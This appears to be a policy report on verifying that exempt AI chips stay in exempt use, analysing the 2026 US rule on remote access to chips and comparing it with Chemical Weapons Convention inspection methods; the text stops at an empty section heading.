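# Verifying that exempt AI hardware stays in exempt use after deployment

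## What is exempted, and what has to be checked afterwards

Some rules on artificial intelligence limit who may buy advanced AI chips, or how large a training run anyone may carry out on them. Such a rule may permit certain uses of the hardware without the licence, cap or ban that would otherwise apply. These *exempt uses* might include running finished AI models for customers, academic research, or recommending products in an online shop. *Diversion* means turning exempt hardware to a use, user or place that the exemption does not cover. Verifying an exemption means finding out, after the chips have arrived, whether diversion has happened.

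Suppose a rule forbids unlicensed training runs of more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations but exempts data centres that only run finished models. An operator declares a site with 10,000 high-end chips, receives the exemption, and spends the first half of the year answering customers' queries. In July it starts training a new model on 4,000 of the chips, while the other 6,000 continue to serve customers. The training run passes the limit a little over ten weeks later. No new company has become involved, and because no chip has left its rack, an inspector who returns in December counts the same 10,000 chips as in January.

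### Training, inference and the units

An AI model of the kind at issue is a long list of numbers, called weights, with instructions for combining them with an input. *Training* is computing that sets or changes the weights. In the basic version, the chips run text through the model, compare its prediction with what came next, and work out which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction. Together, these changes make up the gradient. The chips then apply the changes and repeat the process over trillions of words. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing the weights.

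Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip that does this very fast, and the multiplication is the same whether or not a weight changes at the end. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes about six, of which two make the prediction and four compute the gradient. Training also requires much more communication between chips, because chips that share a training run have to keep exchanging gradients.

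Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would like to see chips that run inference well but train badly, since a verifier could leave them unmonitored, but they say the inference-specialised chips now on sale are "not all sufficiently limited" for that.

Some inference is also part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates *rollouts*, which are outputs or series of actions. A program or a person then scores them, and the scores are used to change the weights. Generating a rollout is the same operation as serving a customer.

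The size of a training run is the total number of *FLOP* it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. By the rule of thumb above, 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens.

US export controls use a different measure, *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. *Aggregate TPP* is the sum over a group of chips. The US rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

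TPP is a property of the hardware, so an inspector can calculate a site's total by counting the chips, looking up the TPP of that model and multiplying. FLOP accumulate with use, so two identical halls of chips can end the year with very different totals.

An H100-class chip running at 40 per cent of its peak (an assumption, but a plausible one for a large run) performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, the forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 72 days on 4,000 of the hypothetical site's chips. That is 8 per cent of the nearly 88 million chip-hours the whole site has in a year.

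The size at which a computing run should cause concern is partly a matter of choice. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call a use of computing large-scale if thousands of high-end chips could do it over several months. They avoid tying the definition to any particular chip because what counts as industrial hardware one year may count as consumer hardware in a later one. They also suggest that a much higher threshold, such as hundreds of thousands of chips, may be more practical.

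### Where the chips are, who uses them and what they compute

The verifier of an exemption has three questions to answer. Is the hardware still there? Who is using it? What is it computing?

Inspectors can verify that the hardware is still there mostly by counting it. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who match chips against unique identifiers and set up cameras to check that none leave, and they rate the counting as feasible within a year. A chip might also give an *attestation* of its location, a cryptographically signed statement that a verifier could test by timing the chip's replies to servers around the world. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the statement, so this method depends on better chip security.

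Counting the chips does not show who is using them, since a customer can rent them over the internet from another continent. The evidence for that comes from business records of contracts, payments and ownership. Under a US licensing rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, one of the conditions is that the company receiving the chips runs rigorous *know-your-customer* checks (inquiries into who its customers are) to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

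Neither kind of evidence shows what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for policymakers, likewise lists the location of computing resources separately from their amount and their split between training and inference.

At the hypothetical site in December, the hardware count is right, the customer list is accurate, the ownership has not changed, and the company that trained the model is the one that holds the exemption. The inspector would have found exactly the same at a site that had done only inference all year. Outside measurements may not reveal the training either. Scher and Thiergart think a determined operator could often disguise training from sensors that record only things like power draw, for instance by accepting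 a run 20 per cent slower that looks more like inference.

An account of how the site used its chip-hours would answer the question. Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, both build on this idea, which they call *compute accounting*. The operator keeps a register of its workloads, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the chip-hours left unconfirmed must be too few for a forbidden run. At the hypothetical site, that means less than 8 per cent of the year's chip-hours, so even a verifier who confirmed nine-tenths of them could not rule out the run.

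### Diversion by removal, by remote access and in place

Diversion can take three forms, and each gives itself away in a different kind of evidence.

| Form of diversion | Is the hardware still there? | Is the declared user using it? | Is it doing exempt work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By removal | No | Usually not | Unknown |
| By remote access | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| In place | Yes | Yes | No |

*Removal* is the familiar kind of smuggling, in which someone takes the chips out of the building and sells or ships them to a user the rule excludes. An inspector can catch it with a physical count if they can tell the real chips from substitutes.

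Diversion by *remote access* gives users abroad the chips' computing power while the chips stay in their racks. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, tightened its limits on chip sales to China. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in data centres in those countries. BIS now says its rules had forbidden this since 2023, a claim the article openly mocks. Whether or not the rentals were legal, even weekly inspections of the data centres might not have revealed them, because every chip could have been where the paperwork said it was.

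If the exemption covers only certain users, renting anyone else remote access to the chips is diversion, even if the customer does something harmless, such as running a chatbot. Forms of diversion can also combine, as when an excluded company rents an exempt site and trains models on it.

In the hypothetical case, the hardware is diverted *in place*, meaning that its location and user stay the same but its work changes. Lawyers have had to stretch trade terms to cover changes of use in which no goods move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as holding that a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use is "considered a 'transfer (in-country)'", as if the chips had changed owners. The prohibited use in that rule is selling computing power to excluded companies, so the rule mainly covers remote access, but the same reasoning would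 apply to a switch from inference to training.

Diversion in place is the hardest of the three to detect, and it is also easy for the operator. The operator in the hypothetical case needs engineers, data and a decision to reassign some servers, but not the trucks, buyers and false papers that a smuggler needs.

### Declared and undeclared hardware

All three forms begin with hardware that the verifier already knows about. A *declared facility* is a site whose operator or government has reported its existence, capacity and activities to the verifier. Finding hidden data centres and undeclared chips is a separate problem that requires different methods: intelligence work, satellite images and records of chip production. It is relevant to verifying an exemption only where the two problems overlap.

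Baker and colleagues draw a slightly different line, between declared and undeclared *uses*. For declared uses, the verifier has to confirm that models and outputs came about as the operator claims and have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared uses, the verifier has to confirm that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that nobody is hiding a data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. In these terms, the July training run is an undeclared use of a declared site. The distinction is useful because a verifier can know a building in detail and still miss what its chips were used for.

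In the same framework, a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest *detection probability*, the chance that a given programme of checks finds a diversion of a given size. Baker and colleagues conclude that the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part, except against a cheat who combines several small violations by different routes. If data centres are easy to hide, even perfect inspection of declared exempt sites will mostly push the forbidden training to hidden ones.

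To detect hidden AI data centres, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret buildings. They point out that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, so a cheat may not need a conspicuous building. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. If an exempt chip goes missing, that breaks the terms of the exemption and may also be the first sign of an undeclared site.

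### What is in force and what is proposed

As of December 2026, US export controls are the rules that apply to AI chips in practice. BIS has restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China and other countries of concern since 2022, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). BIS keeps changing the rules, loosening some and tightening others. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. BIS then published its rule on remote access on 19 November, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. This is an interim final rule, and its public comment period is expected to run until 19 January 2027, according to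 National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so details may still change.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a working model from another field, bans chemical weapons but lets industry use many of the same chemicals. States have made declarations and undergone inspections under it for decades, though none of these have dealt with computing.

International limits on training remain proposals. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat rules on data-centre computing as one of several agreements that states might make. They judge that states could not verify such rules today but could after five years of serious effort, including installing verification hardware in data centres and building a data centre that all sides trust.

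The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more hopeful about some checks, and counts the split between training and inference among the things a verifier could check now or soon. The difference seems to depend on whom the verifier is checking. A cooperative company can open its records to an auditor, whereas a rival state may tamper with the instruments. The Board finds no consensus on checks built into hardware that are strong enough to use between states. Expert estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

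## Writing an exemption that can be checked

The wording of an exemption determines what an inspector will later have to check. Drafters can use four criteria: the amount of computing power, the physical configuration of the hardware, the identity of the user and the purpose of the work. Real rules usually combine them.

| Criterion | Example of an exempt use | What would settle compliance | What can change after delivery |
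|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to 700 H100s | A count of the chips, multiplied by their TPP | More chips arrive, or a customer gets a larger share |
| Configuration | Servers with no fast links between them | A look at cables, switches and network settings | Technicians add cables, or new software joins two sites |
| Identity | Companies with no parent in China | Contracts, payments and ownership records | A customer resells its time, or a new owner buys the customer |
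| Purpose | Recommending products | A trustworthy record of what the chips ran | The operator starts a different program |

The amount is easy to check when the limit applies to a whole site, because an inspector only has to count the hardware. It is harder to check when the limit applies to one customer's share of a larger site, because that share is set in the software that assigns jobs to chips, and the operator can change it without anyone touching a server.

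Configuration is a less solid criterion than it may seem. BIS's October 2022 controls identified restricted chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. In 2023 BIS dropped that test, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), and added a limit on performance density so that buyers could not get round the rule by combining many smaller chips. Bandwidth and density are at least properties of the chip that inspectors can look up, whereas the layout of a data centre is easier to change. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) describes networks from Google, Cisco and Marvell meant to connect AI chips across buildings, campuses and even regions, so two halls that were separate when the chips arrived may be working as one machine a year later.

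A user's identity can be checked against records. BIS considers where the user's ultimate parent is headquartered, not just the user's own address. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that this applies to subsidiaries anywhere in the world. However, the parent can change overnight, and the data centre may learn of the change from news reports.

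The drafters' real concern is often purpose, which is the hardest of the four to observe because counting the chips does not reveal it.

### The threshold of November 2026

The US rule on remote access uses all four criteria. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and added section 744.24 to the US export regulations. Anyone who exports advanced chips or servers, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that gives *restricted companies* access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Being aware that the hardware is very likely going to such a data centre counts as knowing. The Bureau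 decides applications case by case. National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips.

BIS does not specify how much hardware the threshold corresponds to, but National Law Review has calculated this from manufacturers' figures. The last column below applies the same figures to 26,900,000 TPP, the yearly limit of an older exception that BIS has rescinded.

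| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12,000,000 | Most units within 26,900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1,699 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1,285 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 747 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 498 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 | 10 |

An installation of 758 H100s needs only about one megawatt, assuming each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. In May 2025, BIS was telling exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

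The older exception belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era framework that BIS never enforced. Its limit was more than twice the new threshold, but the two measure different things. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the exception covered chips going to one final recipient in one calendar year. The allowance reset every January, so a buyer could have collected about 5,100 H100s in three years. Officials could have checked the total by adding up export records. The new threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can access, whenever the chips arrived, and export records do not show how much they can access.

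Aggregate TPP also doesn't measure how long chips are rented. A restricted company that rents 800 H100s for five hours exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it despite renting about 1,500 times as many chip-hours.

It is also unclear whose access an operator has to add together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same site. Each has 7.9 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule does not make clear whether to count such customers together. Even with a perfect customer list and usage logs, an inspector could not tell whether this site needed a licence.

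An operator that stays below 12 million TPP can still need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now interprets an older control, section 744.23, as covering any data centre where a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing. A site with 400 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, provides 6.3 million TPP, but under BIS's interpretation its chips needed a licence.

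### Linked sites and customers' customers

An operator might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its capacity across sites. For example, three sites with 300 H100s each could all serve one restricted company. Each would provide 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit, and together they would provide 14.2 million. The rule adds up their capacity if they are "linked data centers", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

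This is a configuration test, but inspecting the buildings would not be enough to check it, because nearly every data centre is connected to others. The test is whether jobs and data move between these three as if they were one pool, and the evidence for that is in network settings and job schedules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest. An operator could make or undo that separation largely in software.

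Many data centres rent computing power to companies that have customers of their own. According to the preamble, which Holland & Knight quote, section 744.24 also applies when the data centre's customer is unrestricted but trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. The section could therefore apply to a Singaporean firm that runs a model on rented chips for a Chinese bank. To find out, the operator would have to ask the firm who its clients are, which the firm may consider private.

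BIS leaves much of the customer screening to the companies that sell the chips. Under a note to section 744.24, BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to hand them over. The checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control of the data centre's customers. National Law Review reports that BIS says this is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A register may show where a parent company is based, but control is less clear-cut because voting agreements between shareholders can be private.

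Under the rule, a seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre cannot or will not give enough information to verify compliance. The seller must then resolve the doubt before shipping. This gives data centres a strong reason to answer if they want more chips, but much less reason if they already have all they need. The presumption also does not protect against false answers, because an honest seller will accept a complete and plausible customer list even if it is untrue.

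### A change of use as a legal event

BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, so the licence requirement still applies after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it applies even if the equipment stays in the same building with the same operator, and even if that operator had no part in the original export. The party that uses or transfers the hardware for the restricted purpose must get the licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers that ship without a licence have to tell the recipient in writing that a later change may require one.

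This rule helps a verifier by assigning a date and a responsible party to some diversions that involve no movement of goods, but it does not help the verifier detect them. An ordinary sale of chips leaves an invoice, a delivery note and perhaps a customs record, while a change of use may leave traces only in the operator's own systems. The party that has to declare the change also profits from not declaring it.

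The seller has little reason to check again after the sale. The test in Section 744.24 is what the seller knew at the time of the transaction, so an honest seller's main duty after that is to keep its records until the next order. National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures can detect a change in use after delivery, but this is lawyers' advice about what is prudent.

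A site's exempt status can change without the operator doing anything. Suppose a data centre in Europe rents 800 H100s to an Indian online retailer, which uses them for a customer-service chatbot. If a Chinese group then buys the retailer, the chips still run the same programs, but the site now provides 12.7 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent and appears to need a licence.

Operators that were already serving restricted companies when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's calculation. Applying by then is not enough. The provision applies to a "significant volume" of computing power but does not expressly define that term.

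### The recommender exception

A recommender system chooses which products, videos or posts to show each user. BIS exempts computing power for "commercial recommender systems", at any scale, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. It must base these choices on what users do, what they have bought, or the items' attributes. WilmerHale adds that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content.

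According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier must send BIS a report that includes the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the supplier's checks on the customer. An official could compare the customer and the TPP with contracts and a chip count. None of the three items is evidence of what the chips ran, and the supplier has little way of knowing. Katten, Holland & Knight and WilmerHale mention no inspection, usage log or renewal date attached to the exception, although BIS's export control officers may visit foreign users of controlled goods in general.

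Another exemption in the same rule is much easier to check. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. For these exempt exports, the supplier files a monthly report. According to National Law Review, it must list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. An official can compare each entry with a company register or a shipping document. The report does not need to cover how the chips are used, because the exemption does not depend on use.

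Existing operators cannot be sure that the recommender exception covers them. Katten point to a passage in the preamble that lets operators serving recommenders continue for 90 days, after which they need a licence. That seems to contradict the exception, and Katten advise clients to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

The words "exclusively designed" are hard to apply to a recommender built on a generative model. Suppose a Chinese video platform rents 1,000 H100s abroad for a system that predicts the next video from a user's viewing history, much as a language model predicts the next word. If the system can output only the catalogue numbers of existing videos, it seems to qualify, because it suggests content without creating any. If the platform adapted a general language model for this, the exception is doubtful, because the original model was designed to write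 text. If the system also writes a line such as "because you enjoy camping" above each suggestion, it does not qualify according to Katten, who say that the exception excludes any system that generates text.

An inspector could settle part of this by examining the model. A model of this kind has a fixed list of possible outputs, and if the list contains only catalogue numbers, the model cannot write sentences. The inspector would need access to the model and some assurance that the chips were running it. Even then, the platform could add the written captions in a later software update.

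The condition "exclusively used" causes a problem when an operator lends out its cluster at night. Say a Chinese retailer needs 800 H100s for recommendations during the day but only half of them between one and seven in the morning. If its research lab trains a language model on the spare 400 every night, the retailer's use is no longer exclusive, and all 12.7 million TPP would count towards the threshold. The lab would have 876,000 chip-hours a year, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. An inspector who came at noon would see only recommendations. To find the training, the inspector would need job records that covered the nights and a reason to trust those records.

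If the operator lends the spare chips to a Brazilian university instead, the answer depends on whether the exclusivity requirement applies to the whole data centre or just to the computing power. WilmerHale describes an exception for a data centre that provides computing power *only* for a recommender, and the university's work might disqualify it. Holland & Knight describes an exception for computing power provided exclusively for recommenders. On that reading, the retailer's share would probably still qualify, since the retailer uses it only for its recommender.

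Recommenders have to be trained, often repeatedly, as new clicks come in. The definition describes what the system does for its users and sets no limit on the training behind it, so 5,000 chips that train a recommender would seem to qualify just as 5,000 that run one do. Gradients passing between chips are normally a sign of training, but here they would not show that the operator had broken the exemption. The inspector would also have to know which model the gradients belonged to, what data went into it and what came out. The supplier's report would look the same if the chips were training a language model instead.

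Neither the exception nor the threshold distinguishes training from inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to keep computing power from being used for the "training or running" of advanced models. Under section 744.24, if a restricted company only runs a finished chatbot on 800 H100s abroad, its supplier or data centre needs a licence, but no licence is needed if the company trains a huge recommender on 8,000. The rule therefore has no wording to copy for a policy that exempts inference while controlling training.

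### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS may not have the legal power to regulate remote access, and the provisions on later changes of use are especially open to challenge. Export law has traditionally dealt with goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud provider ships nothing to its user. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed a change in the law to control such access. The bill has not passed.

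The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since restricted companies already cannot receive the chips themselves without a licence. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says it aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. It also maintains that the older section 744.23 already covered much of this remote access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data-centre deals "significant but contestable". Wiley thinks the rule narrows the old position on cloud services but does not, on its face, overturn it entirely.

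BIS's case looks strongest against sellers, because they export something and the agency can ask where it is going and what it is for. The case looks weaker against a foreign operator who exported nothing and only took on a new customer. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that a licence for an existing data centre would lift. If a court upheld sellers' duties but struck down operators' duties, BIS could still ask questions before each shipment, but an operator could afterwards change its customers without a licence.

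### What a checkable exemption should state

The problems with section 744.24 suggest what a better text would contain. The examples show how the recommender exception might read if its drafters had written it for an inspector to check.

- **Hardware.** The exemption lists the chips by serial number and site, and says when connected sites count as one.
- **Amount.** It says whether the limit applies to a site, to each customer or to all restricted customers together, and over what period. A recommender might get 1,000 H100s and a fixed number of chip-hours a month.
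- **Users.** It says how far down the chain of customers the operator must look, and how soon the operator must report that a customer has a new owner.
- **Permitted work.** It describes the work by something an inspector can observe, for example a model that can output only the catalogue numbers of existing items.
- **Training.** It says whether the operator may train models on the exempt chips, which models, and with how many FLOP.
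- **Records.** It names the logs that the operator must keep, nights included, and says who may read them and how the verifier can test them against the hardware.
- **Changes and silence.** It lists the changes that end the exemption, gives the operator a deadline for reporting them, and says what happens to chips already in place if the operator refuses to answer.

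## How the Chemical Weapons Convention checks permitted chemical work

The chemical industry has worked under a verifiable exemption since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that member states use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. The verification annex of the official text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets out their rules in nearly a hundred pages.

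### Purposes not prohibited

The Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone.

The definition also requires the types and quantities of the chemical to fit the purpose, which gives inspectors something they can check, since they cannot observe intent. Nitrogen mustard, for example, is both a blister agent and an old cancer drug. A hospital pharmacy could plausibly need a few grams of it for medical use, but not 200 kilograms. BIS's exception for recommender systems has no such condition, so its text gives officials no basis for asking why a shoe shop needs 8,000 H100s for product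 recommendations.

Most thresholds in the Convention only determine which sites a state must report and which inspectors may visit, whereas the American threshold determines whether anyone needs a licence. Someone who makes a gram of nerve agent to poison a neighbour is making a chemical weapon, even though a laboratory may make a gram for research without telling the OPCW.

Even the chemicals under the treaty's tightest controls have permitted uses. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is one of these chemicals, yet a special rule speeds up shipments of 5 milligrams or less for medical and diagnostic purposes. Armies and rescue services need small amounts of nerve agent to test their masks, detectors and antidotes. A total ban would have stopped this work, so the drafters capped the amounts instead.

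### The most dangerous chemicals

The Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules, roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare, according to a UK government guide for inspected plants (2016). Schedule 1 contains sarin and other chemicals with little or no industrial use.

A state may keep Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may send them only to another member state, normally after both have given the OPCW 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state.

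Most of the production must happen at one site, the *single small-scale facility*, which is subject to physical limits. No reaction vessel there may be larger than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels above 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check these limits by looking at the equipment, without relying on the production records.

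The Convention allows one other facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Other approved facilities may each make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, and the treaty does not limit the number of these facilities. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for those three purposes does not have to declare anything or admit inspectors.

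OPCW monitors declared Schedule 1 facilities most closely. The state must send OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before a new facility starts work, and give the same notice of planned changes. Each year it reports what the facility made and used, and forecasts the next year's production. OPCW can install seals and monitoring instruments. By March 2026, 24 states, including China, India, Iran and the United States, had declared that year's plans for such facilities, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

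### Chemicals that industry uses

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some industrial use but could also easily be used as weapons or to make them. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make inks and dyes, but also mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

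The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals not listed in its schedules. According to the UK government's guide, it covers these plants because they have "versatile production capabilities".

| Type of chemical | State must declare a site above | OPCW may routinely inspect above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g a year; any amount at the single small-scale facility or for protective purposes | The same amounts | 24 hours (72 for the first visit) | No fixed limit; depends on the risk |
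| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year in either case | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A site that handles more than 1 tonne a year of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, must declare it, and a site that handles more than 10 tonnes is also subject to routine inspections. Both thresholds apply to the previous three calendar years, so a plant cannot escape an inspection by stopping production just before it.

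Inspectors have less power at sites that handle less dangerous chemicals. At a Schedule 2 site, they have a right to the records they need to rule out diversion. At a Schedule 3 site or an ordinary organic chemical plant, they see records only if they and the inspected state agree that this would help the inspection. They also need the state's consent to send samples from these sites to an outside laboratory.

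### A Schedule 2 inspection, step by step

Suppose a factory makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. It uses 25 tonnes in its own dyes and sells 12 tonnes to an ink company.

**Declaration.** The company reports to a government office, which makes the declaration to OPCW. Under BIS's *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, companies in the United States report to BIS, which also controls chip exports. By around the start of November, the state declares how much the factory expects to make in the coming year, and in which months. By the end of the following March, it declares how much the factory made in the previous year. If a large order arrives in June and the factory plans an extra batch, the state must declare it at least five days before work begins.

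The declaration lists the owner, the address, the plant's production capacity, and whether the equipment is dedicated to this chemical or can make several. The company also has to state where the thiodiglycol goes: into which products on site, to what kind of buyer, or to which foreign countries.

**First visit and facility agreement.** The OPCW inspects a new site of this size within a year of the first declaration. During the visit, the inspectors assess how often they should return, based on the toxicity of the chemicals, the stocks, the plant's capacity, and how easily someone could convert the site to making toxic chemicals. They also draft a *facility agreement* between the OPCW and the state, which sets the frequency of visits and the detailed inspection procedures so that the inspectors and the company do not have to negotiate access during each visit. The two sides have 90 days to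 conclude the agreement unless both think it unnecessary.

For inspections after the first, the state gets at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the factory. The notice includes the site and the inspectors' names. On arrival, the inspectors get a briefing of at most three hours. Government escorts may accompany them. In its manual, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and help resolve the inspectors' doubts.

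Inspectors follow the chemical through the plant, from the delivery of raw materials, through the pipes and reaction vessels, to storage and waste. They choose which items to look at and may interview staff in the presence of the state's representatives. If they want a photograph, someone from the factory or the government takes it. They compare the declaration with production logs, purchase records and sales invoices.

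**Sampling.** Factory staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch. The inspectors analyse them on site with OPCW equipment where possible, and the state may keep a portion of every sample. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two approved laboratories analyse it. Sampling is meant to reveal scheduled chemicals that the factory has not declared, particularly any from Schedule 1. It is less useful for measuring how much of a declared chemical the factory made.

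**The test of non-diversion.** For that, the inspectors can draw up a *mass balance*. Matter does not disappear, so everything that entered the plant must have left it, turned into something else or still be there. Say the factory began the year with 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol in its tanks and made 40 tonnes:

| Thiodiglycol available | Tonnes | Where it went | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 4 | Used in the factory's dyes | 25 |
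| Made during the year | 40 | Sold to the ink company | 12 |
| | | Waste | 1 |
| | | Stock on 31 December | 6 |
| **Total** | **44** | **Total** | **44** |

If the tanks contain only 3 tonnes at the end of the year, the factory has 3 tonnes to explain.

A factory could leave a secret batch out of the table, but it would still need raw materials. Suppose each tonne of product takes at least 0.7 tonnes of a certain feedstock. The declared 40 tonnes would then need at least 28 tonnes of feedstock, and if the factory used 35, it could have made up to 50 tonnes of product. The extra 7 tonnes of feedstock may have an innocent explanation, such as a poor yield, but BIS's chemical regulations require companies to account for unreacted material as waste or as recycled starting material.

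Other parties also record some of these figures. The ink company has its own delivery notes. States report their imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals by country, so the OPCW can compare one state's declared exports to another with the imports that the other state declares.

The accuracy of the mass balance depends on the factory's measurements. If its meters are off by 1 per cent, the error on 40 tonnes is 400 kilograms, and a diversion smaller than that could be mistaken for measurement error.

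**Report.** The inspectors give the state their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, and the state's representative signs to confirm having seen them. The inspectors have ten days to write a confidential final report. The state can add comments before the report goes to the OPCW's Director-General, who must ask the state to explain any remaining uncertainties.

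### Managed access

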